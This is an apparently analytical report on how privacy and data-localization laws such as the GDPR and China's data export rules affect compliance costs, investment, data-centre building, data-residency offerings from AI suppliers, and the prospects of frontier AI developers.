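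Google's gains were largest in visitor statistics, where its share rose by 1.4 percentage points from 39%. In advertising it gained 0.4 points from 27%. In video players it lost 1.1 points, though it still had about three-quarters of that market. Google therefore gained share in the services that collect the most personal data, which fits the idea that websites were looking for a safe supplier. Peukert and colleagues are cautious about attributing these changes to the law, since other events could have coincided with it. Their main records came from computers in California, and some sites may have shown those computers different trackers, but data from European users' browsers led to the same overall conclusion about vendor use.

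Evidence from web vendors applies only partly to AI. A website can drop an analytics tool and keep running, and in 2018 many sites probably had tools they didn't need. A company that has built a product around an AI model can't simply remove the model, though it may be able to switch to another. The web studies are therefore better evidence of which suppliers customers keep when they are worried about compliance than of how much a privacy law would reduce demand for AI.

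### How much more ordinary firms pay for data

Demirer and colleagues studied the customers of one of the world's largest cloud providers, whose records show how much data each firm stored and how much processing it bought. They compared European firms with American ones in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud computing before the law. Their sample contained about 37,000 firms, from software companies to manufacturers. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms by the second year and did 15% less processing. Their storage may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk. The results were similar for start-ups alone.

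To turn this into a cost, the researchers estimated how easily firms can replace data with computing. When data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, firms reduce their ratio of data to computing by only about 3 to 4%, so a noticeable fall in that ratio implies a large rise in the cost of data. The researchers put the average rise at 22%, which includes the cost of security, handling customers' requests and the risk of fines, as well as storage.

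| Industry | Data stored | Processing | Cost of data | Total production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25% | −15% | +28% | +0.62% |
| Services | −18% | −10% | +20% | +0.16% |
| Manufacturing | −40% | −32% | +15% | +0.08% |

The figures in the last column are much smaller because data is a small part of firms' costs. In software, the 28% rise in the cost of data raises the combined cost of data and computing by only 5.3%, because most of that combined cost is computing. Data and computing together make up about 12% of a software firm's costs, so its total costs rise by about 0.6%. The last step relies on industry surveys and an earlier French study, and the plausible range for software is 0.3% to 1.6%.

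The cost of data rose by 29% for the fifth of firms with the fewest employees. The increase was smaller in each larger size group, falling to 14% for the largest fifth. If this gap of 15 percentage points affects total costs in the same proportion as the average increase does in software, it amounts to about a third of 1% of a software firm's costs. This gives large firms an advantage, but it is small compared with ordinary differences in price or quality. Firms that used computing most productively also faced smaller increases, which may be relevant to AI developers.

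These estimates leave out multinationals and fixed costs, and the argument about size rests mainly on fixed costs. Demirer and colleagues did, however, check whether American and European firms became multinational at different rates after the GDPR, and found no difference. If compliance costs had kept many American firms out of Europe, we would expect fewer of them to have expanded abroad.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) gives more direct evidence of fixed costs because it uses company accounts. It covers about 277,000 companies with patents, all outside the EU, and compares industries that sell a lot to European consumers with industries that sell little. Profits fell by 2.1% at the technology companies most exposed to Europe, while sales didn't change. Wage bills and one-off expenses rose, but ordinary operating expenses did not. The fall in profits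 was no longer statistically detectable from 2019, as one would expect if companies mostly paid a one-off cost to make their systems compliant. Frey and Presidente do not insist that the GDPR caused the fall.

Even a one-off cost can protect established firms, because each newcomer still has to pay it. Facebook recruited about 1,000 people, including engineers and lawyers, in response to the GDPR, which few younger companies could do. Frey and Presidente found signs that small companies suffered more. The estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms when size was measured by number of employees, but there was no difference when it was measured by sales. Their database contains too few small and unproductive firms to establish whether small firms lost more.

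### AI start-ups and their investors

The compliance burden may be greater than the cross-industry average for companies whose main product depends on data. In *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI start-ups and found that those with European customers were significantly more likely to have created a job to handle the GDPR or to have moved resources to it. In a ten-person company, one such job would be a tenth of the staff. Training data and frequent updates mattered most to start-ups that used neural networks, the type of model behind today's chatbots. But start-ups vary in how much they depend on data. According to *Understanding How Startups Use AI* (2025), about 37% of respondents in earlier rounds of an AI start-up survey rated training data as most important.

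Investors also pulled back from young European companies. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes work by Jia, Jin and Wagman on venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. It was greatest in the first six months, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

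Comparing Europe with the United States could exaggerate Europe's loss of investment. If an investor moves $10 million from a company in Berlin to one in Boston, Europe loses $10 million but the gap between the two regions grows by $20 million. Jia, Jin and Wagman got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, so this kind of diversion is less likely to explain the whole fall.

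Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amounts by 13%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. Joint deals between American and European investors became about 37% more likely, mostly because Americans joined European-led deals. A local partner may find it easier to judge whether a start-up complies with European law. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* puts the lost American investment at more than $1.58 billion a year across 24 EU countries.

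American money matters especially for expensive projects because Europe has so few large funds. Jia and colleagues cite a count of 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion in the United States since 2013, against 11 in the EU. A European company hoping to build a frontier model would need several of the largest investors at once. However, the records end in 2019, before the boom in generative AI. Investors who avoided a small advertising company over privacy law might not avoid a promising AI laboratory for the same reason.

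### From the GDPR to frontier models

All these studies measure the effects of a whole privacy law, and none separates the cost of its transfer rules from the cost of its other requirements, such as consent and security. Demirer and colleagues' sample is especially unsuitable for isolating the cost of transfer rules because it includes only firms that used data centres in either Europe or the United States but not both. This excludes the companies most likely to send data across the Atlantic. In 2018, American companies that had joined the Privacy Shield scheme could also receive European data under an adequacy decision. Transfer rules may therefore have added little to the costs in any of these studies.

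Localization laws could cost more per country than the GDPR. A company that complies with the GDPR can sell throughout the EU, whereas ten countries with localization laws may require ten sets of machines and ten groups of local advisers. A small company can replace the large fixed cost of building its own data centres with a monthly bill by buying data residency from a cloud provider, though that provider may well be a hyperscaler.

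Even so, compliance looks cheap next to frontier training. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but we can make a rough estimate starting from Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens require about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The biggest models of late 2025 used roughly a thousand times as much computing, according to Epoch AI's comparison, or about 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of that size takes 330 million chip-hours and costs about $660 million.

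If frontier computing kept growing fivefold a year, a training run in late 2026 would cost about $3.3 billion on the same chips, and somewhat less on newer ones that do more work per dollar. These figures cover only the final run, not staff, data or failed experiments. The $20 million from the earlier example is 3% of the lower figure and 0.6% of the $3.3 billion. The highest survey figure, $70 million, is about 2% of the $3.3 billion. An investor willing to spend that much on computing is unlikely to refuse to fund another $20 million in legal costs.

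Revenue is also a poor guide to what a young frontier developer can afford, because most of its money comes from investors. For a developer with $200 million in revenue and $5 billion in cash, the $20 million compliance bill would equal 10% of revenue but only 0.4% of cash.

Demirer and colleagues' method gives a similar answer. An AI developer spends a far larger share of its budget on computing than an ordinary software firm, but storage is a small part of that computing spending. If storage made up 2% of the developer's total costs and became 14% more expensive, as it did for the largest firms, total costs would rise by about 0.3%. This is a rough guide at best, because a developer that needs hospital records also has to pay for access and negotiation.

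Large developers may have a more lasting advantage in the data they already hold. Google can use records from its own products to improve a model without another company's agreement, provided it has a legal ground to do so. A new laboratory with few users would have to get similar records from someone else, and both sides would have to worry about liability. These records are useful mainly in post-training, and spending more on computing would not replace them. No study has measured how much difference this makes to frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier as new companies without a large existing base of users, so the obstacle can't be absolute.

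Compliance is a much heavier burden for developers below the frontier. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for medical clinics might spend $1 million on computing. If its compliance costs matched the survey figure for small and medium-sized businesses, $1.7 million, it would spend more on compliance than on computing. Such a company is also more likely to need the health or financial records that localization laws cover, and to sell to customers who have never heard of the company.

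Losing small companies could eventually mean fewer frontier developers, if some of them would have grown into rivals of the leaders. The drop in early-stage deals gives this argument some support. But very few start-ups try to pre-train a frontier model, and those that do tend to begin with far more money than an ordinary start-up raises, so early-stage deals could fall by a third without reducing the number of start-ups that try.

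Compliance costs are more likely to affect who sells AI services than who can build frontier models. If small specialist suppliers disappear, a clinic that still wants an AI service may buy it directly from a frontier developer or a hyperscaler. The largest firms would then have a bigger share of AI revenue even if the number of companies able to build these models stayed the same.

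## Do the laws bring computing into the country, and who runs it?

Some countries get more data centres after adopting strict transfer rules, mainly those whose businesses sell directly to consumers. The records don't show who owns the new sites or whether any of them contain AI chips. The companies that now offer to run leading AI models inside a country are mostly the American developers and cloud providers that already lead the market. They install enough capacity to run finished models, which is a much smaller commitment than training new ones there.

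### Data centres before and after strict rules

Kässi and Lehdonvirta used their scores on the seven-level scale to test whether stricter laws lead to more data centres. They followed the 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and counted a country's rules as strict once they matched the GDPR, which 71 countries' rules did by 2024. They took the number of data centres opened each year, net of closures, from a commercial property database. Across all countries and years, 68% of these counts were zero, and the highest was 189 in one country in a single year.

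A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because companies were building data centres all over the world in these years. The researchers therefore ran an event study, which counts time from the year each country tightened its rules. They took each group of countries that tightened in the same year and measured how its annual openings changed. From that they subtracted the change over the same years in countries that had not yet tightened or never did, and then they averaged the results across groups. In its simplest form the equation is

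Y_ct = α_c + η_t + β × D_ct + ε_ct

Y is the number of openings in country c in year t. α is the country's usual level, η is the worldwide change that year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. D switches from 0 to 1 when the country adopts strict rules, so β is the number of extra openings per year once the rules are in place.

| Countries | Extra openings a year (β) | Standard error | Openings a year before strict rules |
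|---|---|---|---|
| All 158 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 3.19 |
| Industries closer to consumers | 1.33 | 0.66 | 3.98 |
| Industries further from consumers | 0.08 | 0.29 | 2.18 |
| Higher GDP | 1.05 | 0.58 | 4.81 |
| Lower GDP | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Larger population | 1.12 | 1.49 | 4.70 |
| Smaller population | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Across all countries, the effect is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 sites a year to a gain of 2.6. The increase is clearest in the half of countries whose industries are closest to the final consumer, where openings rose by about a third. The interval for this group, 0.02 to 2.63, only just excludes zero. Kässi and Lehdonvirta assume that industries closer to the consumer handle more personal data; a retailer, for example, handles more than a mine.

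Splitting the same data several ways makes it more likely that an effect will appear by chance. When Kässi and Lehdonvirta corrected for their six subgroups, the results for consumer-oriented countries (p = 0.18) and richer countries (p = 0.32) were no longer significant. Both became significant again (p = 0.001 and p = 0.007) once the researchers capped the most extreme yearly counts. Capping is reasonable when a single country can open 189 sites in a year, but a finding that depends on it is suggestive at best.

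### Other explanations for the new sites

Governments that pass privacy laws often promote their digital industries at the same time, with tax breaks or better internet links. To separate the effects of the two, Kässi and Lehdonvirta repeated the analysis for sites that mine cryptocurrency. These sites also need buildings, electricity and internet links, but they process no personal data, so a transfer rule gives nobody a reason to build one. If general support for data centres had caused the increase, the number of mining sites should have risen too, but it did not. The test can't rule out every such policy, because a government that tries to attract cloud companies may refuse to help cryptocurrency miners, who use a lot of power and employ few people.

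Other checks support the same conclusion. Before countries tightened their rules, openings there were not growing faster than elsewhere. The estimated effect is larger when the researchers count only the strictest laws than when they include milder ones, although few countries have the strictest kind. Adding measures of how well each state enforces its laws hardly changes the results.

The researchers also checked whether the new sites would otherwise have opened in neighbouring countries, and found that openings in the rest of the region stayed flat. They did not test whether sites moved between continents, which they think unlikely because distance slows responses. Messages between continents typically take more than 80 to 100 milliseconds, compared with less than 20 within a region. That argument is weaker for AI, because a chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer, so an extra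 tenth of a second matters little, and a training run has no users waiting.

Another limitation is that the study scores only general privacy laws. It places India at level 1, among the countries without strict rules, even though India requires companies to store payment data in the country. If banking or health rules bring data centres to countries like this, the comparison group also gains data centres, and the study underestimates the effect of localization. The opposite problem arises in the EU, where all members count as having strict rules. The GDPR lets data move freely among them, so a company can comply by building in Ireland and never open a site in Portugal.

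### How building can rise while computing falls

Demirer and colleagues found that European firms bought less processing after the GDPR, which seems hard to reconcile with more data centres. Kässi and Lehdonvirta offer a model in which both happen. A firm can compute at home at price p_L or abroad at the lower price p_R, and the law requires it to do at least a share ω of its computing at home. Its average price is then

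p = p_R + (p_L − p_R) × ω

A stricter law raises ω and so raises p, and the firm buys less computing in total. A larger share of the smaller total has to be local. If α measures how strongly output responds to computing, total demand is proportional to p^(−1/(1−α)), and local computing is ω times that total. Suppose α is 0.5 and a new law raises the required local share from 20% to 50%. With the remote price fixed at 1 and the firm's initial computing set at 100, the model gives:

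| Local price | Total computing after the law | Local computing, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 94 | 20 → 47 |
| 1.2 | 89 | 20 → 45 |
| 5 | 36 | 20 → 18 |

When local computing costs only a little more than computing abroad, the law more than doubles the amount done locally, which gives a data-centre company a reason to build. When it costs five times as much, firms cut their computing so much that the local amount falls too. In general, local computing rises when p_R(1 − α + αω) > αω p_L. Local sites also have a fixed cost, which large countries can spread over more customers. A small country with expensive power might end up with higher prices and no meaningful data centre of its own.

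The model also implies that local firms pay for the extra construction. If computing at home were already cheaper, they would do it without a law, so any law that changes their behaviour must raise their costs. This puts AI start-ups that process a lot of personal data at a disadvantage against foreign rivals outside the law's reach.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta designed the model to match the pattern they had found, so the match is not independent evidence for the model. They also tested one further prediction, that strict rules should attract more building where electricity is cheap. They had no comparable prices for so many countries, so they used the total electricity each country generated in 2010. Countries that generated more had a larger increase in openings, but these were mostly the richer countries (the correlation with the GDP grouping is 0.73), which saw a larger increase anyway. The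 result therefore can't establish that cheap power made the difference.

### What the count of sites leaves out

If the estimates are right, strict rules account for about 22% of the data centres in the consumer-oriented countries that adopted them. The contents of those sites matter a great deal for AI, but a site with ten thousand ordinary servers for shop websites counts the same as one with ten thousand AI chips, and the records don't distinguish sites that train models from sites that only run them.

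A second database lists the backup power installed at each site, which gives some idea of the site's size. By this measure, consumer-oriented countries added an average of 17.3 megawatts a year before strict rules and 78.7 megawatts a year more than that afterward. That increase is surprisingly large, since the number of sites rose by only a third. The database lists each site's present capacity under the year it opened, so it doesn't reliably show when capacity grew. Even if the increase is accurate, the extra capacity would take almost 13 years to add up to a gigawatt, and companies are now building single AI campuses of that size or more.

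The evidence on ownership is also incomplete. The property records cover listed companies and large private operators best, so they would partly miss a wave of small domestic cloud providers. Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that if hyperscalers built most of the new sites, localization could entrench them even as it achieved its stated aim. To see who supplies local AI capacity, we have to look at what the suppliers sell.

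### Storage in one country, computation in another

Suppliers use "data residency" for two different promises. Under a storage promise, the supplier keeps saved files and conversations in the chosen country but can still send each request to a model running abroad. Under an inference promise, the model itself runs in the chosen country. Storage is much cheaper to offer because it needs only ordinary disks rather than AI chips.

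OpenAI offered local storage, which is cheaper to provide, before local inference. *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) announced storage in Europe in February 2025, and by October the company had added nine more locations, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced in-region inference for ChatGPT's business customers, but only in the United States and Europe. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, customers can now choose among ten regions for storage but only three for inference, with the United Arab Emirates as the third. Customers in the United Arab Emirates get GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, without image generation or the newer memory feature.

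Even OpenAI's inference promise covers only the work done on AI chips. OpenAI may still extract the text from an uploaded PDF, check a user's login or route a request on ordinary processors elsewhere. A law that requires all processing to stay in the country might not allow that. If a bank uploads a customer's statement and a server abroad extracts the text, the statement has left the country before the model reads it. The bank could avoid this by extracting the text itself.

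### OpenAI's service in India

OpenAI began processing some requests in India on 12 November 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026) reported that the service covers one model, GPT-6 Luna. Customers can reach it only through Responses and Chat Completions, two interfaces that let a company's software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI's head of enterprise sales for India said some businesses had held off using AI for important work because they needed the processing done in the country. The company named financial services as one of the sectors where this matters most.

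Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI's India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026), an article that its publisher prepared with an OpenAI system's help, lists considerable restrictions on the service. The customer must have Zero Data Retention, a setting under which OpenAI generally keeps no record of the content. The model accepts text and, with extra approval, images, but it returns only text. It cannot use OpenAI's hosted tools, which elsewhere let a model search the web, look through a customer's files or run code on OpenAI's servers. The service also excludes ChatGPT.

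A bank that wants to draft replies to payment disputes can use its own software in Mumbai to find the transaction, send the details to GPT-6 Luna and save the draft. If the bank wants the model to look up past cases or check a calculation by running code, it has to build those tools itself or buy them from someone else in India. It also can't switch to a stronger OpenAI model for a difficult case, because the direct service in India doesn't offer one.

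Three months earlier, in August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced that two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, would run in India on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Bedrock sends each request to Mumbai or Hyderabad and never outside India. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* noted that a third model in the series, GPT-5.6 Sol, was missing, and neither company has explained why.

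These arrangements bring OpenAI little training data. OpenAI's *Your data* states that the company doesn't train on what customers send through its API unless they opt in, and under Zero Data Retention it has almost nothing to train on. OpenAI therefore earns revenue from Indian banks but probably doesn't get the payment dispute records that could help its next model handle such disputes better.

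### What the other suppliers offer

Anthropic relies on cloud companies for nearly all of its local processing. Customers of its own service can choose processing in the United States or anywhere, but it stores their data only in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. Customers in India that need local processing can get it through Amazon's Bedrock, which runs Anthropic's model, Claude, under the same Mumbai-and-Hyderabad arrangement as OpenAI's models, according to Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026). In Europe, customers can choose particular countries through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

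| Supplier | Where a customer can have requests processed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, directly | United States, Europe, United Arab Emirates, India, Australia, Japan | One model in India; storage only in several other countries |
| Anthropic, directly | United States, or anywhere | Storage only in the United States |
| Amazon | United States, Canada, EU, Asia Pacific, Japan, Australia, India | Choice of models varies by place |
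| Microsoft | Single regions, or zones such as the United States or EU | Choice of models varies by place |
| Google | Regional data centres; Gemini also runs on equipment at the customer's own site | Choice of models varies by place |
| Mistral | Europe, or the customer's own machines | Models rank below the American and Chinese leaders |

Mistral, a French developer, is the exception in this list because it publishes the weights of many of its models. A hospital in Kenya could run one on its own servers, and Mistral would not need a data centre there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a different advantage, because they already have sites in many countries and can rent them to developers who don't. Localization may therefore make frontier developers more dependent on hyperscalers like these, as Anthropic is in serving its Indian customers.

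Residency costs customers little. OpenAI charges 10% more for residency on its newer models, and Anthropic charges 10% more for processing only in the United States. AWS's *Regional availability by models* notes that worldwide routing is cheaper for some models than routing within one area. In the model above, a 10% premium would reduce total computing by only about 6% while local computing more than doubled. These surcharges are an imperfect measure of local costs, though. Anthropic's applies in the United States, where most of the world's AI chips already are, so it probably pays for the loss of flexibility more than for expensive power or land.

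Flexibility to use chips in other countries is worth more to a small supplier, which needs proportionally more spare capacity. Suppose a local cloud needs 100 chips on average to serve its customers, and demand fluctuates with a standard deviation of 20. To have enough about 98% of the time, it needs two standard deviations more, or 140 chips, which is 40% above its average need. A supplier nine times as large, with customers whose demand fluctuates independently, has a standard deviation of only 60. It needs 1,020 chips, 13% above its average of 900. Real customers' demand tends to peak during the same office hours, which narrows the gap, but a rule that confines requests to one country makes it harder for either supplier to use spare chips elsewhere.

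### Foreign legal reach and sovereign clouds

A server in Mumbai is subject to Indian law, but if an American company runs it, that company is also subject to American law. In 2013 the US authorities, investigating drug trafficking, demanded emails that Microsoft stored on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that the law then in force did not cover data stored abroad. Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets the authorities use a warrant or other valid order to require a provider to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored.

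The law applies to any cloud or communications provider with enough of a legal presence in the United States, so it may cover a European company with an American business. Courts can also order a parent company to produce data that a subsidiary holds. A provider can challenge an order that conflicts with another country's privacy law, but if it loses, it has to break one law or the other. The United States can make agreements with other governments that let each side request data directly from the other's companies, and Britain signed the first one.

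For AI, how long a supplier keeps data may matter more than where. The CLOUD Act applies to data that a provider has, so a supplier that deletes each prompt after answering has little to hand over. Even under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI can hold an encrypted form of recent prompts on the chips for up to 24 hours, and it keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material. Customers can also encrypt their stored data with keys they control, but this helps less during inference, because the model normally has to process the prompt unencrypted.

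Sovereign clouds are meant to put some legal distance between the data and a foreign government. In the weaker version, the American company still owns the service but separates it from the rest of its business. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has its own European companies and staff who live in the EU. This makes casual access from the United States harder, but it doesn't settle whether an American court could treat the data as under Amazon's control.

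France has gone further by having French companies run American software. Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. If Google has no access to a customer's files, an order served on Google can't easily produce them. The customer still depends on Google for updates, and Google still earns money from the arrangement. A local company can also run its own software and open-weight models on its own machines. It usually still needs American chips, but no foreign supplier can read the prompts or withdraw the model.

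Losing access to a service is a separate risk from surveillance. If Washington ordered American companies to stop serving a country, the chips in a local data centre would remain, but OpenAI could switch off its model. Kässi and Lehdonvirta treat strict transfer rules partly as insurance against this kind of dependence, but the rules offer much less protection if the company that builds the local data centre is also American.

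### Larger incumbents or more room for local clouds

Demand for data residency may mainly extend the reach of the largest firms. Indian banks that want their AI requests processed in the country can now turn to Amazon or OpenAI, so they don't need a local supplier. A localization rule favours local firms only until foreign firms install enough chips to comply. Few local companies can match the scale of foreign investment in India. Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI's India Gambit* puts Microsoft's commitment to the country at $17.5 billion. India's huge market would attract such money anyway, so the localization rules don't account for all of it.

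Residency may instead give local clouds a chance, because foreign developers offer only part of their range. A bank in India that wants to deal directly with OpenAI can't buy the best closed model with local processing, but it can buy GPT-6 Luna without hosted tools. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, so a local cloud running the latest open-weight model, with file search and code execution added, might offer a better service than that. India also has unused computing capacity. Business Standard reports that Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, has launched what it calls a sovereign platform for AI agents, in partnership with IBM. The choice of an American partner suggests that supplying every part locally is hard.

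Open-weight models don't guarantee business for local clouds, because hyperscalers can download them too. Amazon already rents out several alongside its closed models. A local cloud has to compete on price, service or legal independence, and it starts with fewer customers to share the cost of its spare chips. Legal independence is probably its strongest selling point, since Amazon can more easily match it on price and service. It is uncertain how many customers will pay for that independence. Defence ministries and some hospitals may insist on it, while most companies seem likely to accept an American supplier with a server in the right country.

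On present evidence, the first interpretation fits India better, because the largest suppliers already run popular closed models inside the country. But there are no figures for how much regulated business each supplier has won, and OpenAI's direct service is less than a month old. The suppliers' advantage could also shrink if foreign developers hosted their strongest models only in their own countries, because customers with localized data would then have more reason to choose open-weight models.

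Neither outcome would do much to create a frontier developer. Suppose a local cloud had $500 million a year in revenue from customers who need data residency and kept a fifth of it, $100 million, as profit. It would need 33 years of that profit to pay for one training run at the $3.3 billion estimated earlier for late 2026. Investors would have to pay for the rest, and their decision would depend far more on the cloud's researchers than on its protected customers.

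## Did closing its data borders help China build frontier developers?

China's data export laws probably did little to create its leading AI laboratories. The government had blocked Facebook and Google before those laws took effect, which gave Chinese internet companies users and revenue that later helped the country's AI industry. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the laboratories closest to the frontier, started in 2023 without a large user base to protect. Talent, money and published research explain their rise better than protected data does.

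### The infant-industry argument

Economists have long debated whether a country should shelter a new industry until it can compete. A new steelmaker has higher costs than its foreign rivals partly because it has made less steel. If it loses all its customers to cheap imports, it never gets the practice it needs to lower those costs. A temporary tariff lets it sell steel at home while its costs come down.

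The argument is stronger for digital services because their users produce data. A search engine improves by recording which results people click. If Google served China's users, it would collect those clicks and extend its lead over Chinese search engines. Keeping Google out gives a Chinese company the click data, along with advertising revenue to spend on engineers and data centres. The company would have had little chance of buying the same data from Google. China also has more than a billion internet users, enough for several domestic companies to grow large and still compete with one another.

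Chatbots collect even more. If 100 million people each exchange 1,000 tokens a day with a chatbot, they produce 36.5 trillion tokens a year, over twice the 15 trillion in a large pre-training corpus. Much of that text is repetitive, and the model wrote a good part of it. Developers benefit most from seeing where users corrected an answer or whether the code they asked for worked, which they can use in post-training.

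John Stuart Mill argued that protecting an industry is justified only if it can eventually survive without protection, and the economist Charles Bastable added that the later gains must outweigh the cost of protecting it. Suppose a ban on foreign services costs users $1 billion a year for five years, after which the stronger domestic industry brings the country $0.6 billion a year indefinitely. At a 5% discount rate, the costs are worth $4.3 billion today and the gains $9.4 billion, so the ban passes Bastable's test. If the industry needs 20 years to catch up, the costs rise to $12.5 billion and the gains fall to $4.5 billion.

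For data localization to help build frontier developers, the protected companies must also collect data that the best models need and use it to build those models. Shopping records may greatly improve a shop's recommendations but do almost nothing for a general-purpose model.

Trade policy specialists disagree about whether governments should be free to try this. IISD (2026) lists industrial policy among the aims of data rules. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) warn that trade agreements could stop governments from regulating where data goes. The American think tank ITIF, which lobbies against such rules, calls them "digital mercantilism". ITIF (2024) counted 144 restrictions in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017, and ranked China the most restrictive.

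Closing the border to data can also hurt the country that is behind. *Production, Trade, and Cross-Border Data Flows* (Chang, Cong and colleagues, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which companies at home and abroad use data as an input. In the model, a wide gap in how well two countries use data can reduce or stop trade between them, and letting data cross the border eases this problem and makes people better off.

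### What China's data laws require

Three laws form the core of the system. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in China. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires government departments to list the important data in each region and industry, and extends export controls on such data to companies outside critical infrastructure. It also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission.

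The Personal Information Protection Law followed in November 2021 and covers personal data in every sector. It gives exporters three main routes. A company can pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It can instead obtain a certificate from an approved body, or sign the regulator's standard contract with the foreign recipient. The first detailed procedures caught so many routine transfers that foreign businesses complained, and in March 2024 the regulator relaxed them:

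| What an ordinary company exports in a calendar year | Procedure since March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Personal information about more than 1 million people, or sensitive information about 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certificate |
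| Personal information about fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None |

A Shanghai company that wants to send three million users' chatbot conversations to engineers in Singapore needs a security assessment. It would need no procedure to send 60,000 users' conversations, unless some contained sensitive information, such as medical details. The 2024 rules also exempt transfers that a company needs for hotel bookings, cross-border purchases or managing staff. A company can assume its data isn't "important" unless the authorities have told it otherwise or published a list that includes the data.

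China has continued to loosen some of these rules. Free-trade zones can list the data that need an export procedure, and companies there can export the rest freely. In November 2024 the government announced an initiative for international cooperation on data flows. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* describes this as surprising after the sweeping localization requirements of 2017. Detailed rules for the certificate route took effect in January 2026, along with amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that raised fines and added a commitment to support AI research.

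### Website blocking and chatbot licences

China's data localization laws don't forbid foreign companies from serving Chinese customers. Apple stores Chinese users' cloud files in China, Tesla stores data from its Chinese cars there, and both still do business in the country. The Great Firewall, a separate policy, keeps out Google and Facebook by blocking their websites and apps. The government uses it mainly to control political information, though it may also help Chinese companies.

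A third policy covers AI services directly. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to register it and usually pass a security review, which includes tests of how it answers political questions. American developers also stay away by choice. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, and in 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who had been accessing its models anyway. Chinese users would therefore still mostly use Chinese chatbots even if China repealed all its data export laws.

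The data laws also probably didn't create China's internet giants, because Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were already among the largest internet companies in the world when the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. Any protection that helped them grow must have come from the firewall or from other rules on foreign companies.

Data enters China much more easily than it leaves. The export laws don't restrict what a Chinese developer brings in, so a company in Hangzhou can rent a server in Singapore, crawl English-language websites and copy the text home. A foreign developer can also crawl public Chinese pages, but not all of them. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) describes Chinese government websites that block visitors from abroad.

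The asymmetry has limits. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, providers of public chatbots should not train on information that the authorities have blocked, though scientific papers and computer code are mostly unaffected. Individuals who get around the firewall without permission also risk penalties. *Blocking the Giants* (Sun, 2024) cites a case from 2023 in which the authorities confiscated 1 million yuan from a software engineer for work done through a VPN, a service that disguises where a user is connecting from. Some universities and foreign-owned companies have permission to use a VPN.

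### How data rules weaken foreign apps

Protection can work only if it weakens foreign rivals in the home market. The best evidence that data rules do this comes from mobile apps. In *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, Sun and Trefler (2023) studied 35,575 apps from 2015 to 2020 to find out how much AI helped each app win users abroad, and whether it helped less where governments restricted data.

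To estimate how much AI each app used, the researchers had a language model compare the text of 63,679 AI patents owned by app developers with the descriptions of each owner's apps. They assumed that a closer match meant the app contained more AI. Successful companies can also afford more AI, so a simple comparison would have confused cause and effect. The researchers therefore relied on differences in AI use that they could predict from factors outside the company. An app is likely to use more AI if its developer's country has plenty of AI resources and its type of app depends heavily on AI, as social networks do and most games don't.

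Leaving out the terms for each company, industry, country and year, their equation is

ln(foreign users) = β × ln(1 + AI) − θ × restrictions × ln(1 + AI)

β measures how much AI raises foreign use when a country has no restrictions, and θ measures how much restrictions weaken that effect. Sun and Trefler split the restrictions into two OECD indexes. One covers transfer rules and local storage requirements. The other covers different obstacles for foreign services, such as limits on downloads, streaming and advertising, or an obligation to open a local office. Each term in the table shows how far β falls when a country moves from no restrictions to the strictest in the data.

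| Sample | Fall due to transfer and storage rules | Fall due to other rules | AI's effect on foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 countries | 0.123 | 0.434 | From 13.2-fold to 7.5-fold |
| 25 largest economies | 0.325 | 0.356 | From 20.3-fold to 10.3-fold |

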